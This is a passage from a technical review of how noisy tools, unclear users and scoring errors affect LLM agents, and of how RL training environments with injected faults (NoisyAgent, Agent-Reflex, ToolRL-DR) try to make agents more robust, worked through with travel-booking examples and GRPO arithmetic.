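The evidence on explicit reasoning, in which a model works through the problem in writing before it acts, is more contradictory. Tian and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-35B solved 41.9% of tasks with reasoning and 37.2% without. Without reasoning, it also did worse than an older Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and they infer that reasoning helps more than size. This comparison with the older model is weak because the two models come from different generations and are nearly the same size. Comparing Qwen-3.5-35B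 with and without reasoning is better because the model stays the same. But without scores on the same tasks without noise, we can't tell whether reasoning made the model more robust or just better at the tasks.

Wang and colleagues, in contrast, report that reasoning models were less robust in most settings because they tended to treat noise as an important signal and build an explanation around it. However, their main results for tool noise on τ²-bench suggest that reasoning models were more robust. The table shows the share of the clean score that each model lost.

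| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 22% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 33% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 39% | 37% |
| GLM-4.5 | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 37% | 38% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45% | 47% |

Six of the eight models lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning than without, and the two Gemini models lost only a slightly larger share. Measured in points, though, Qwen3-Max lost more with reasoning (31) than without (23), because reasoning raised its clean score from 57 to 87. The pattern disappears on the search questions, where Qwen3-Max lost 33% with reasoning and 23% without, while Gemini-2.5-Flash lost less with reasoning.

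A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the agent has something to check its information against. In a retail task, it can look up an order again or compare two records. When a search returns a plausible but false passage, thinking longer about it may only produce a better argument for the wrong answer. None of the three benchmarks tests this directly. To do so, researchers would have to run the same model on the same faults with reasoning on and off, both with and without a second source available.

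The newest models in these papers belong to the generation of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their scores are weak evidence about later models such as GPT-6 Astra. Noise may still lower the performance of later models, since Xu and Wu found that one unhelpful line in an error message usually kept Astra from recovering.

### Frequency times harm

AgentRobustBench puts a fault in every noisy task, although real faults are much rarer, because the effect of rare faults is hard to detect. If 8% of tasks met a temporary error and each error lowered the chance of success by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by only 2.4 points. In a sample of 199 tasks, about 16 would contain an error, and the drop would be smaller than the margin of error of 6 or 7 points. The benchmark therefore measures how much harm a fault does when it occurs, rather than how much harm faults do over a month.

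To set priorities, a team has to combine the harm with a frequency from its own logs. With $N$ tasks, the expected number of extra failures is

$$N \sum_k f_k h_k$$

where $f_k$ is the share of tasks that meet fault $k$ and $h_k$ is the drop in the chance of success when they do. Logs usually give a rate per call, which the team has to convert. If 2% of calls fail and a booking takes four calls, about 8% of bookings meet at least one failure:

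$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 0.08$$

The next table applies this to 10,000 bookings. The points lost to typos, temporary errors and misleading labels roughly follow AgentRobustBench, and the other numbers are invented.

| Fault | Bookings affected | Points lost when it occurs | Extra failures | Cost per failure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary tool error | 8% | 30 | 240 | 5 euros | 1,200 euros |
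| Typo in the request | 20% | 8 | 160 | 2 euros | 320 euros |
| Outdated fare | 2% | 60 | 120 | 50 euros | 6,000 euros |
| Misleading tool label | 1% | 40 | 40 | 20 euros | 800 euros |

Typos do the least harm per occurrence, but in this example they cause four times as many failures as misleading labels. Misleading labels would have to affect 4% of bookings to cause as many failures as typos. Temporary errors cause the most failures, but most of them end with an apology and a second attempt. The outdated fare causes half as many failures as temporary errors but costs five times as much, because the traveller discovers it on her card statement.

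The most expensive fault may not be the easiest to fix. If an engineer can spend a day adding safe retries for searches and prevent half of the failures from temporary errors, the team saves 600 euros a month. Verifying every fare with a second supplier might prevent most of the 6,000 euros in losses, but it would require a new contract and slow down each booking.

The sum also assumes that faults occur separately. Suppose an unclear request lowers success by 10 points and a shortened hotel list lowers it by 20. Together they could lower it by more than 30 points if the agent needs the full list to work out what the traveller meant. They could also lower it by less, because some bookings would fail with either fault alone. A team can check the most common combinations by injecting both faults into the same tasks.

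An average frequency can be especially misleading for faults in the tool registry. A timeout affects only some bookings, but a misleading label stays in the registry until someone corrects it. Across many companies, perhaps 1% of bookings involve such a label, but for a company whose hotel tool is mislabelled, the figure may be close to 100%. If the label lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points, that company would have about 4,000 extra failures in 10,000 bookings.

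## Why simulated environments are cleaner than deployment

Many agents learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the choices in high-reward rollouts more likely. An agent practises handling a timeout or an outdated fare only if its training environment contains one. Most training environments are simulations, and the usual ways of building them remove nearly all such faults and add a few that real services don't have.

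### Code with a database behind it

One common method is to have language models write a small working version of a service. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts with only the name of a domain, such as "job seeking". The table applies its steps to travel.

| Step | In a travel environment | Noise it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the tools | `book_flight` needs a flight number from a search | Descriptions that no longer match the tool, since the code follows the description |
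| Derive the database from the tools | Booking implies a table of flights and a table of bookings | Conflicting sources, since the tools share one set of tables |
| Write and test the database code | A debugging model repairs it until every test passes | Corrupted records |
| Write and test the tools | The tests compare the database before and after each call | Crashes, and success messages for calls that did nothing |
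| Fill the database and run a reference solution | A flight and a hotel within 600 euros exist | Missing records and impossible tasks |

A tool passes a test if it makes exactly the expected change or rejects an invalid request with the error its schema defines. Tu and colleagues treat any other failure as a defect to repair. The agent still sees errors, such as when it enters a date in the past, but it causes nearly all of them itself. It could therefore learn that an error means its arguments are wrong. That lesson is harmful after a server error, when the right response is often to repeat the same call. This may be one reason the small model in AgentRobustBench so often changed correct arguments after an injected error.

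*ScaleEnv* also adds irrelevant records to the database, with more for harder tasks. The agent has to find the right flight among many, but all the records are accurate and correctly formatted.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) presents 191 environments, each written as one Python program, with 18.6 tools on average. One model makes 100 test calls, including invalid ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the code and judges whether each result is right, and the researchers discard any environment that passes less than 85% of the time. They acknowledge that their environments don't simulate delays, network problems or the error patterns of real systems.

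An 85% threshold lets some bugs through. *Agent-World* (2026), which has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools, keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. A failed test doesn't prove that the tool is wrong, because the same model writes the tool and its tests. But some of the tools kept probably contain bugs that recur on every call and have no planned recovery path. Dong and colleagues largely followed the same method for *Agent-Reflex* but kept only tools that passed every test.

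*Agent-World* takes its data from the web instead of inventing it. A research agent collects records on a topic, stores them in a database and expands them over several rounds. This makes the records more realistic but doesn't make them change as they would on a live service. In the formal models of both *Agent-World* and *ScaleEnv*, only a tool call can change the outside world. When the agent writes to the user instead,

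$$s^{\text{env}}_{t+1} = s^{\text{env}}_t$$

In the simulation, the fare for a 212-euro flight can't rise while the traveller decides, and nobody else can take the last seat. A booking that timed out can't go through a minute later. The simulation therefore rules out some of the most expensive faults in deployment, even if every tool is otherwise realistic.

### A language model that plays the tools

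*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, which simulates tools with a language model instead of code. The model receives the tool specifications, the output format, the conversation so far and one example run. It writes plausible tool responses, including error messages. At the end, it also judges whether the agent succeeded and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

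In one case, the agent asks for a customer's profile, which the example run doesn't contain. The simulating model reuses details from the conversation, such as the reservation number, and makes up a date of birth and an address on "Main St". Its reasoning includes the statement that it can fill the other fields with plausible data.

The invented address isn't wrong within the simulation, because no stored record contradicts it. It becomes a problem if a later call returns a different one. With a real service, the agent could resolve the conflict by finding the authoritative source. In the simulation there is no correct address to find, and another lookup only produces more invented text. The final reward offers little protection against this, since the same kind of model assigns it from the same transcript.

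Li and colleagues also produce written example runs for training. Before using them, they discard starting examples in which the agent didn't finish the task, repair broken JSON in tool calls, and drop runs that call nonexistent tools. This keeps such mistakes out of the training data, but it can also remove examples of an agent noticing and correcting them.

Agents can still learn a lot from simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench rose from 23.8 to 49.3 after training on simulated runs, and to 51.0 after further reinforcement learning with simulated tools. But τ²-bench also uses simulated services and a simulated user, so the gain doesn't show how well the agent would handle a real airline's systems and customers.

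### Stored replies

Researchers can also record what real services return and replay it. An early example is StableToolBench (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which addressed a problem with an older test. That test used thousands of public web APIs, and many of them changed or stopped working, so scores from different months weren't comparable. StableToolBench returns a stored reply when it has one, and uses a language model to imitate services that are no longer available.

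Stored replies keep the odd formats and extra fields of real services, which invented replies may lack. But they don't change over time, and if the recording keeps only successful replies, they also omit outages. They also create an inconsistency that a real service wouldn't have. If the agent books the last seat on a flight and then repeats its search, the recording still lists the seat as free.

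### A language model that plays the user

The simulated user is a language model with a hidden goal and a set of personal details. In *ScaleEnv*, the details include everything the task requires, such as the user's location, permissions and history. The goal stays fixed. A real user may not have a booking code to hand, may change plans, or may stop replying.

Chen and colleagues build on a simulated environment in *Learning to Act under Noise*, and point out that the standard way of constructing one restricts users to clear and helpful behaviour. Dong and colleagues add that user simulators often follow fixed templates and rarely correct an agent that has gone wrong.

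A pilot study in *EnvScaler* suggests how much a cooperative user can help. Song and colleagues gave models the same 50 scenarios in two forms. The agent either got the complete task at the start or had to get the details from a simulated user, which should be harder.

| Model | Average score with the full task at the start | Average score with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | 37.5 | 46.1 |
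| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 67.1 | 63.1 |

Three of the four models scored higher with the simulated user. With only 50 scenarios, the smaller differences could be chance. The largest probably arose because the conversation continues until the simulated user considers the task complete or the agent reaches the step limit. The user therefore effectively checks the agent's work, which few real customers would have the patience to do.

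An agent trained with one simulated user and tested with another may still struggle with people. Chen and colleagues used a Qwen model as the user in training and GPT-4.1 in testing. This shows that the agent can cope with a different language model, but both models may share habits that people don't have. A better check would be to give people and simulated users the same goals, then compare how often the agent succeeds and what goes wrong in the conversations.

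### Why developers keep training clean

Reinforcement learning needs very many tool calls. Chen and colleagues train on 32 tasks at a time with 64 rollouts each, or 2,048 per batch. In Song and colleagues' pilot study, an agent given the full task from the start made roughly 15 calls on average. If each rollout takes 15 calls, one batch needs about 31,000. A live service that allows 60 calls a minute would take eight and a half hours to answer them, and at one cent per call they would cost about $307. The reinforcement learning in Simia ran for 64 steps, which at one such batch per step would take 23 days and cost nearly $20,000.

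By comparison, Song and colleagues spent about one dollar to generate each environment and six cents per scenario. Cheap environments also make large experiments possible. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models while varying the tools, tasks and databases in a pool of 458,752 synthetic tasks. They found that as data grows, adding more varied tools and databases helps more than adding more tasks.

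Practice on live services would also do harm. If each of the 2,048 rollouts bought a ticket to Vienna, the airline would reserve seats for passengers who don't exist. Tu and colleagues note that safety policies restrict what agents may do with real services, so training there includes few tasks that change anything. An agent could practise searching for flights but would rarely practise booking them.

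Simulations also make it easier to assign rewards. *EnvScaler* turns each task into a list of conditions on the final database, and the reward is the share of those conditions that are met. For the Vienna trip, the conditions could be a flight that arrives before noon on 9 March, a room for two nights, and a total of at most 600 euros. An agent that books the right flight and room but spends 640 euros would get two thirds of the reward. *ScaleEnv* instead compares the final database with a stored correct version. It ignores generated booking codes, requires exact prices and dates, and accepts free text that means the same as the stored text. Both methods need full access to the database, which no airline would give a training program.

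Finally, every rollout can start from an identical copy of the database. If the ticket price differed between two rollouts, a higher reward in one might reflect the lower price rather than a better decision.

### How a tool failure can make a correct agent look wrong

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with others on the same task. If rollout $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

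$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent attempts the Vienna booking eight times and does everything right each time. In two rollouts, the airline's tool stops working permanently. The agent retries, finds no alternative, and truthfully tells the traveller that it couldn't book the flight. The final database contains no ticket, so these two rollouts get a reward of 0, while the other six get 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollouts each have an advantage of 0.58 and the other two each have −1.73. Training therefore discourages each honest report about three times as strongly as it encourages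 each success.

With enough rollouts, much of this averages out, because outages also hit agents that behave badly. But agents that make more calls meet more outages. Suppose each call has a 5% chance of a failure that ends the task. An agent that books the trip in four calls gets through 81% of the time, and one that adds a call to check the fare gets through 77% of the time. If the check catches every wrong fare, it raises the average reward only when more than 5% of fares are wrong:

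$$0.95^5 > 0.95^4(1-w) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 0.05$$

where $w$ is the share of wrong fares. If 3% are wrong, the reward favours skipping the check. Most travellers would probably prefer a failed booking to an unexpected charge, but this reward scores both as 0. With perfectly reliable tools, the check is worthwhile whenever any fares are wrong, unless the reward also penalises extra calls.

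Song and colleagues suggest that unreliable rewards are especially harmful to small models. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-1.7B gained only 2.4 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, while Qwen3-8B gained 8.7. However, the smaller model may instead have found fewer successful solutions to learn from. Developers who add noise to training, including Chen and colleagues and Dong and colleagues, keep the tasks solvable, which prevents the two misleading zeros in the first example.

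### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap $G(\pi)$ is a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real world. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025), which covers robotics and other fields, defines it for a policy that learned in the simulator. Researchers have to test the same policy in both places. They also have to calibrate the measure and apply it identically, since otherwise the difference may come from the scoring. If a booking agent completes 80% of its trips in simulation and 50% with real customers and suppliers, and both figures count the same things as success, the gap is 30 percentage points.

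Agents and robots are trained in simulation for similar reasons, and their simulators simplify reality in similar ways. In most robot simulators, an action takes effect at once, while real motors respond with a delay. Simulated booking tools also return results at once. Da and colleagues report that traffic-signal policies trained in simulators can hardly handle real traffic. This example is even closer to the case of language-model agents, because traffic depends on people.

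The comparison with robot simulators is weaker in other respects. A robot simulator often shows the policy the complete state of the world, but *ScaleEnv* and similar environments already hide the database and the user's goal from the agent. Their observations are too clean mainly because whatever a tool returns is true. Software can also be copied exactly, unlike the friction of a floor. A test copy of an airline's booking system could behave just like the original, apart from its data, load and connections. But an airline can change its software overnight, while the physics that a robot simulator approximates stays the same.

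Success is also harder to measure for many agent tasks. It is usually easy to see whether a robot has fallen over, but whether a hotel booking succeeded depends on what the traveller wanted, and the simulator and the real service may record the outcome differently.

### Losses without injected faults

The multilingual tests that Liu and colleagues cite in their paper on the sim-to-real gap show that error rates can rise sharply without any tool faults. All five models made the fewest errors in English, followed by Igbo, Hindi and Chinese. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate, for example, was 10.0% in English, 18.0% in Igbo, 40.0% in Hindi and 49.5% in Chinese.

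Models have almost certainly trained on far more Chinese text than Igbo, so unfamiliarity with the language can't explain that order. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so names that a model copies from the request may match what the tool expects more often, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, training on varied English requests would not expose the problem.

Scores from tests on real MCP servers can be unreliable, even though these tests should give more direct evidence. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts reviewed 496 completed tasks from four tests. They examined each request, the agent's calls, the results and any changes to the environment, then compared their judgement with the official verdict. They disagreed with 92 verdicts, or 18.5%.

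| Test | Tools | Method of scoring | Tasks reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Simulated | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Simulated | Checks of calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Real MCP servers | A language model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Real MCP tools | A language model judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

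An error rate doesn't show how far a score is off, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. On τ²-bench, the official scoring wrongly failed eight tasks and wrongly passed three, so the corrected score is only about 4.5 points higher. In one disputed failure, a user asked what her remaining flights would cost after two cancellations. The agent correctly answered 708 dollars, but the scorer checked for "1628", which included the cancelled flights. In one disputed pass, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a person without starting either return. The agent passed because the expected database was unchanged.

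The disputed pass also matters for training, because *EnvScaler* and *ScaleEnv* base their rewards on the final database too. A program can check such a reward thousands of times with little compute, but it will consistently reward the wrong behaviour if the stored conditions are wrong.

Scores can also change between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had independently had the average chance of success (69.4%), the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points, or less if some tasks were consistently easy or hard. Something may therefore have affected many tasks in the same run, such as the state of a service or a change in how strictly the judge scored. But 23 runs are too few to be sure, and the experiment doesn't separate the agent's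 variation from the judge's.

The audit used one model on τ²-bench and a different one on the other three tests, so its error rates don't show that live tests are generally harder to score. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have an interest in finding faults in other benchmarks, because they present their own, Tool-Veritas, as a better alternative. Still, their examples are specific enough to show that scoring errors can look like a sim-to-real gap. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks in both settings, but only the live scorer makes mistakes, marking one in ten successes as failures. The live score is then 72%, and the 8-point gap comes entirely from scoring errors.

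### Separating noise from harder or unfamiliar tasks

An agent may also do worse in deployment because real customers make harder requests. To separate this from noise, the booking team can test the same agent on simulated and real requests, each with clean and faulty tools. The team can test real requests with clean tools by replaying logged requests on a test copy that returns correct and complete results. The table shows invented success rates.

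| | Clean tools | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated requests | 80% | 65% |
| Real requests | 68% | 50% |

The total gap is 30 points. Noise lowers performance by 15 points on simulated requests and 18 on real ones, so it accounts for half of the gap or slightly more, and the requests themselves account for the rest. The estimates differ because faults do more damage on the real requests, and a test with only simulated requests would have missed the extra 3 points. The lower-right figure will match actual deployment only if the faults resemble those in the team's logs.

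The agent's 12-point loss with clean tools may arise because the real requests are harder than the simulated ones, or only because the agent is unfamiliar with them. The real requests are probably harder if people and models that never trained in the simulator also do worse on them. If a little extra training on similar requests removes most of the loss, the cause was probably unfamiliarity.

*EnvScaler* provides some evidence on how models handle unfamiliar environments. Song and colleagues trained one model on the half of their environments most similar to BFCL's and another on the least similar half. Both improved by about the same amount, so the models seem to have learned general habits of tool use that transfer to new subjects.

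Training is less certain to help with new kinds of problems. Some BFCL tasks leave out a tool the agent needs, so it has to notice the gap and ask the user. Training on example runs from *EnvScaler* raised Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary multi-turn tasks from 32 to 47%, but its score on tasks with a missing tool went from 33.5 to 33.0%. Song and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which contained no missing tools. Reinforcement learning in environments built the same way then raised the missing-tool score to 36% for this model, and from 24 to 34% for Qwen3-4B. An agent can therefore improve on a kind of problem it never met in training, but in these tests the gain varied widely between two closely related models.

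## Training agents with noise put in

Developers can prepare an agent for faulty tools and unclear users by putting such faults into its training environment, which is a form of domain randomization. If a share $\rho$ of the rollouts contains noise, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$(1-\rho)\,V^{\pi}_{P_0} + \rho\,V^{\pi}_{P_h}$$

where the two $V$ terms are the success rates with clean and noisy tools. The formula suggests that a team that cares only about noisy conditions should set $\rho$ to 1. In practice, too much noise can prevent the agent from learning at all.

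### How an agent learns from its rollouts

Once GRPO has calculated each rollout's advantage $\hat{A}$ within its group, it maximises the following for each piece of text the agent wrote:

$$\min\big(w\,\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The ratio $w$ is the text's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a successful action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain in that update, so one lucky rollout can't change the agent much. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant, uses one ratio for the whole rollout.

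If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that task. Suppose it attempts the Vienna booking eight times. If noise leaves it a 30% chance of success, all eight attempts fail only 6% of the time. If the chance is 5%, all eight fail 66% of the time:

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

Noise therefore has to be frequent enough for the agent to practise on, but mild enough that some attempts succeed.

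### Which noise to put in

Some developers already train large models this way. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model trained in more than 10,000 simulated environments from over 20 fields. Meituan analysed the noise found in real use, added several types to these environments, and made the noise more complex as training went on. The company credits this with making the model more robust. The model scored 88.2% on τ²-bench and 29.3% on VitaBench, but these scores can't confirm that claim because they come from the standard versions of the tests and reflect the entire training recipe.

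Smaller experiments show more clearly what the noise contributes. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen and colleagues present NoisyAgent, which trains agents with noise from both users and tools. Before a rollout starts, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model may rewrite the simulated user's instructions to make them vague, inconsistent or long-winded. During the rollout, it alters some tool results so that they contain an error, missing data, false information or irrelevant detail. The goal stays the same. For example, a simulated traveller may not mention her budget, but the reward still requires a trip within 600 euros.

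*Agent-Reflex* covers a narrower range of noise. Dong and colleagues replace tool returns with errors from the eight families they found in replayed benchmarks, such as timeouts and refused permissions. All eight produce a visible error, so an agent can learn to recover from a failed search but gets no practice with a search that returns the wrong fare.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn to handle a fault it never meets in training. Their method, ToolRL-DR, builds on ToolRL, which uses GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,000 single requests. They replaced clean requests with noisy ones drawn evenly from the 16 observation, action and reward types in AgentRobustBench, such as typos, duplicate tools and misleading labels. They included none of the six errors that appear after a tool call. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the last two columns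 calculated from the reported gaps.

| Training of the 3B model | Clean requests | After a tool error | Reward noise, such as misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8 | 37.1 | 16.2 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 | 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, all clean | 63.8 | 32.3 | 18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, half noisy | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, all noisy | 64.3 | 41.2 | 31.2 |

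Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the transition gap, the difference between accuracy on clean requests and accuracy after a tool error, was about 27% smaller with fully noisy training than with clean training (23.1 points compared with 31.5). But the gap was only 23.7 points before any tool training, so noisy training mostly avoided the widening that clean training caused. Accuracy after an error was still 4 points higher with noisy training than in the original model.

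After imitation training on clean examples, the model handled clean requests about as well as before but almost never recovered from an error. A likely reason is that the examples contain no failed calls, so the model learns to make one call and then stop.

The model recovered accuracy by retrying more persistently. After an error, the clean-trained model failed in 808 cases, compared with 702 for the model given fully noisy training. Failures where the model made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while those where it made a wrong call rose slightly, from 428 to about 462.

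This result is evidence that an agent can get better at retrying without practising it directly. But AgentRobustBench rewards a correct retry after every error, so the result doesn't show that the agent learned when to retry.

Training only on observation and action noise raised accuracy on reward noise (misleading labels) from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included reward noise raised it to 30.3%, so training on the other two kinds alone gave a little over a third of that improvement.

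*When Simulation Lies*, an abstract on the International Conference on Machine Learning website, reports the same figures for a benchmark called RobustBench-TC. It describes the same study under another name, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

### What share of the rollouts to disturb

NoisyAgent puts noise into at most half of the rollouts for each task. Chen and colleagues compared this with other arrangements on VitaBench's delivery tasks, using the Qwen3-8B model. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

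| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean rollouts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Clean and noisy rollouts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Clean and noisy rollouts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

An agent trained with noise in every rollout scored only 1.5 points higher than the untrained model in the noisy test, and lower than an agent trained without noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled noise destabilises training.

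The share of noisy rollouts may not be the only cause. NoisyAgent increases the noise based on a comparison of clean and noisy rollouts. The agent trained with noise in every rollout had no clean ones for this comparison, so it may also have lacked a working schedule for increasing the noise. The description of the experiment is unclear on this point.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, varied the amount of noise more gradually. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent searches for transport, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that meets the user's constraints. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was "not available". They tried error rates from 0 to 10%, then tested each trained model with reliable tools.

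The final success rate changed little at error rates up to 5%. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and its success rate dropped noticeably. Wu and colleagues explain that frequent failures keep the agent from completing tasks, which leaves it with too few rewards to learn from.

An error rate per call understates how many rollouts contain an error. The successful example runs that prepared the model for this training averaged 9.2 tool calls. With nine calls, a 5% error rate affects 37% of rollouts and a 10% rate affects 61%:

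$$1-0.95^9 \approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad 1-0.90^9 \approx 0.61$$

Learning worsened somewhere between these two shares, which is broadly consistent with NoisyAgent's limit of half. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of noise.

A separate experiment by Wu and colleagues supports their explanation. Hard tasks make successful rollouts rare, as frequent faults do. The same 3-billion-parameter model completed 25.9% of the test tasks after training only on hard tasks, compared with 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

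But this study can't show whether noise makes an agent more robust, because every test used reliable tools. The model trained with 10% errors could have been the best at handling failed calls. The error message is also a poor model of most temporary faults, because it describes the tool as unavailable when the next call to it has at least a 90% chance of working.

ToolRL-DR is an exception to the pattern. After training on noisy requests alone, its accuracy on clean requests was 64.3%, about the same as after clean training. This may be because each training task needs only a single response, so the difficulty added by a typo or a misleading label doesn't accumulate over a long series of calls.

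The half-noisy model did almost as well as the fully noisy one. Zhou and colleagues describe a dose response, in which more noise in training leads to smaller losses. This holds for reward noise but not for observation noise, where the half-noisy model lost 4.9 points, the clean-trained model 2.0 and the fully noisy model 0.9, all within the margin of error. With tool errors, the two noisy models lost the same amount.

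Dong and colleagues added noise to a quarter of the rollouts. They tried other proportions and found only minor differences, so the exact proportion may not matter much within a moderate range.

### How hard to make the noise, and when to raise it

An agent that can't yet complete a booking with working tools has little to gain from faulty ones. NoisyAgent therefore starts with clean rollouts and adds noise in steps. To decide when to move on, Chen and colleagues measure the gap

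$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{clean}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{noisy})$$

on the same tasks. When $\Delta$ for a type of noise falls below 0.05, they make that noise harder and apply it to more rollouts, up to the limit of half. Harder noise means more frequent disturbances to the tools or a more difficult user. If the agent completes 60% of clean bookings and 57% of those with shortened hotel lists, for instance, the lists become incomplete more often.

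The rule has a weakness, because the gap is also small when the agent fails at nearly everything. On VitaBench's travel tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B succeeded in 1.75% of clean attempts and 0.75% of noisy ones. Under the rule, this one-point gap would count as adaptation, even though noise removed more than half of the few successes. Choosing tasks the agent sometimes solves reduces this problem. Requiring a minimum clean success rate, or measuring the share of successes lost, would address it more directly.

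Chance can also trigger an increase in difficulty. At the maximum share of noise, half of the 2,048 rollouts in a NoisyAgent batch are noisy. At a success rate near 50%, the measured gap between clean and noisy rollouts would have a standard error of about 2 points. If the noisy rollouts were split among seven types of noise, the standard error for each type would be over 4 points. A true gap of 8 points for one type would appear smaller than 5 in about a quarter of batches, so it would be safer to average several batches before raising the difficulty.

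The evidence that the schedule helps is weak. In the noisy delivery test, raising the difficulty gradually scored 1.5 points higher than keeping it fixed, a far smaller effect than that of mixing clean and noisy rollouts. The scores fit a test of 100 tasks with four attempts each, so the 1.5 points amount to six attempts out of 400 and could easily be chance.

### Scoring clean and noisy rollouts

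Clean rollouts usually succeed more often than noisy ones, so GRPO's group average depends on whether the group includes both. Suppose the booking agent makes four clean rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and four noisy rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. Pooled scoring uses the average of all eight, 0.5, while separate scoring uses 0.75 for the clean rollouts and 0.25 for the noisy ones.

| Rollouts | Pooled advantage | Separate advantage |
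|---|---|---|
| Three clean successes | +1 each | +0.58 each |
| One clean failure | −1 | −1.73 |
| One noisy success | +1 | +1.73 |
| Three noisy failures | −1 each | −0.58 each |

Pooling the clean and noisy rollouts gives an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every success gets +1 and every failure −1. With separate scoring, the average is 0.75 for clean rollouts and 0.25 for noisy ones, and both standard deviations are about 0.43. Separate scoring therefore reinforces a noisy success, such as a rollout in which the agent noticed an outdated fare and checked it, three times as strongly as a clean success.

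NoisyAgent scores noisy and clean rollouts separately. It compares each rollout with others made under similar conditions, so a noisy one doesn't receive a lower score merely because its tools were worse. Chen and colleagues argue that separate scoring also keeps either kind of rollout from dominating the update and makes training more stable.

Agent-Reflex pools the rollouts. Dong and colleagues want genuine failures to remain part of the agent's experience "without letting them form a contrast of their own". Pooling may also help by limiting the reward for luck. Two noisy rollouts can encounter very different faults, and one may succeed only because its fault was milder. Separate scoring would give that lucky rollout +1.73.

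Both methods can fail when all four clean attempts succeed and all four noisy ones fail. Separate scoring gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. Pooling gives the clean attempts an advantage of +1 and the noisy ones −1, which discourages whatever the agent did after the fault, including truthfully reporting that the booking failed, even though no noisy attempt did better.

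The number of rollouts may explain the two choices better than the stated reasons do. Agent-Reflex runs eight rollouts per task, and only two of them contain noise. With separate scoring, those two would have zero advantage whenever they got the same reward. At a 25% success rate, that happens 62.5% of the time:

$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$$

NoisyAgent has many more noisy rollouts to compare. The paper is inconsistent about whether it uses 64 or 32 rollouts per task, but up to half (32 or 16) contain noise. The main ablations in the two papers don't test the scoring method on its own, so there is little direct evidence that either method is better.

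### Teaching the agent how to recover

The agent can infer from a final reward of 0 that the booking failed, but not which of its calls caused the failure. Agent-Reflex adds more specific guidance in three stages.

Dong and colleagues first had nine models attempt the same tasks, with a 20% chance that each tool call would return an error. They then paired successful and failed attempts at the same task, and another model identified what the successful agent had done differently. This produced 1,170 recovery rules for 557 environments. For a travel environment, a rule might be to look up a timed-out booking before repeating it.

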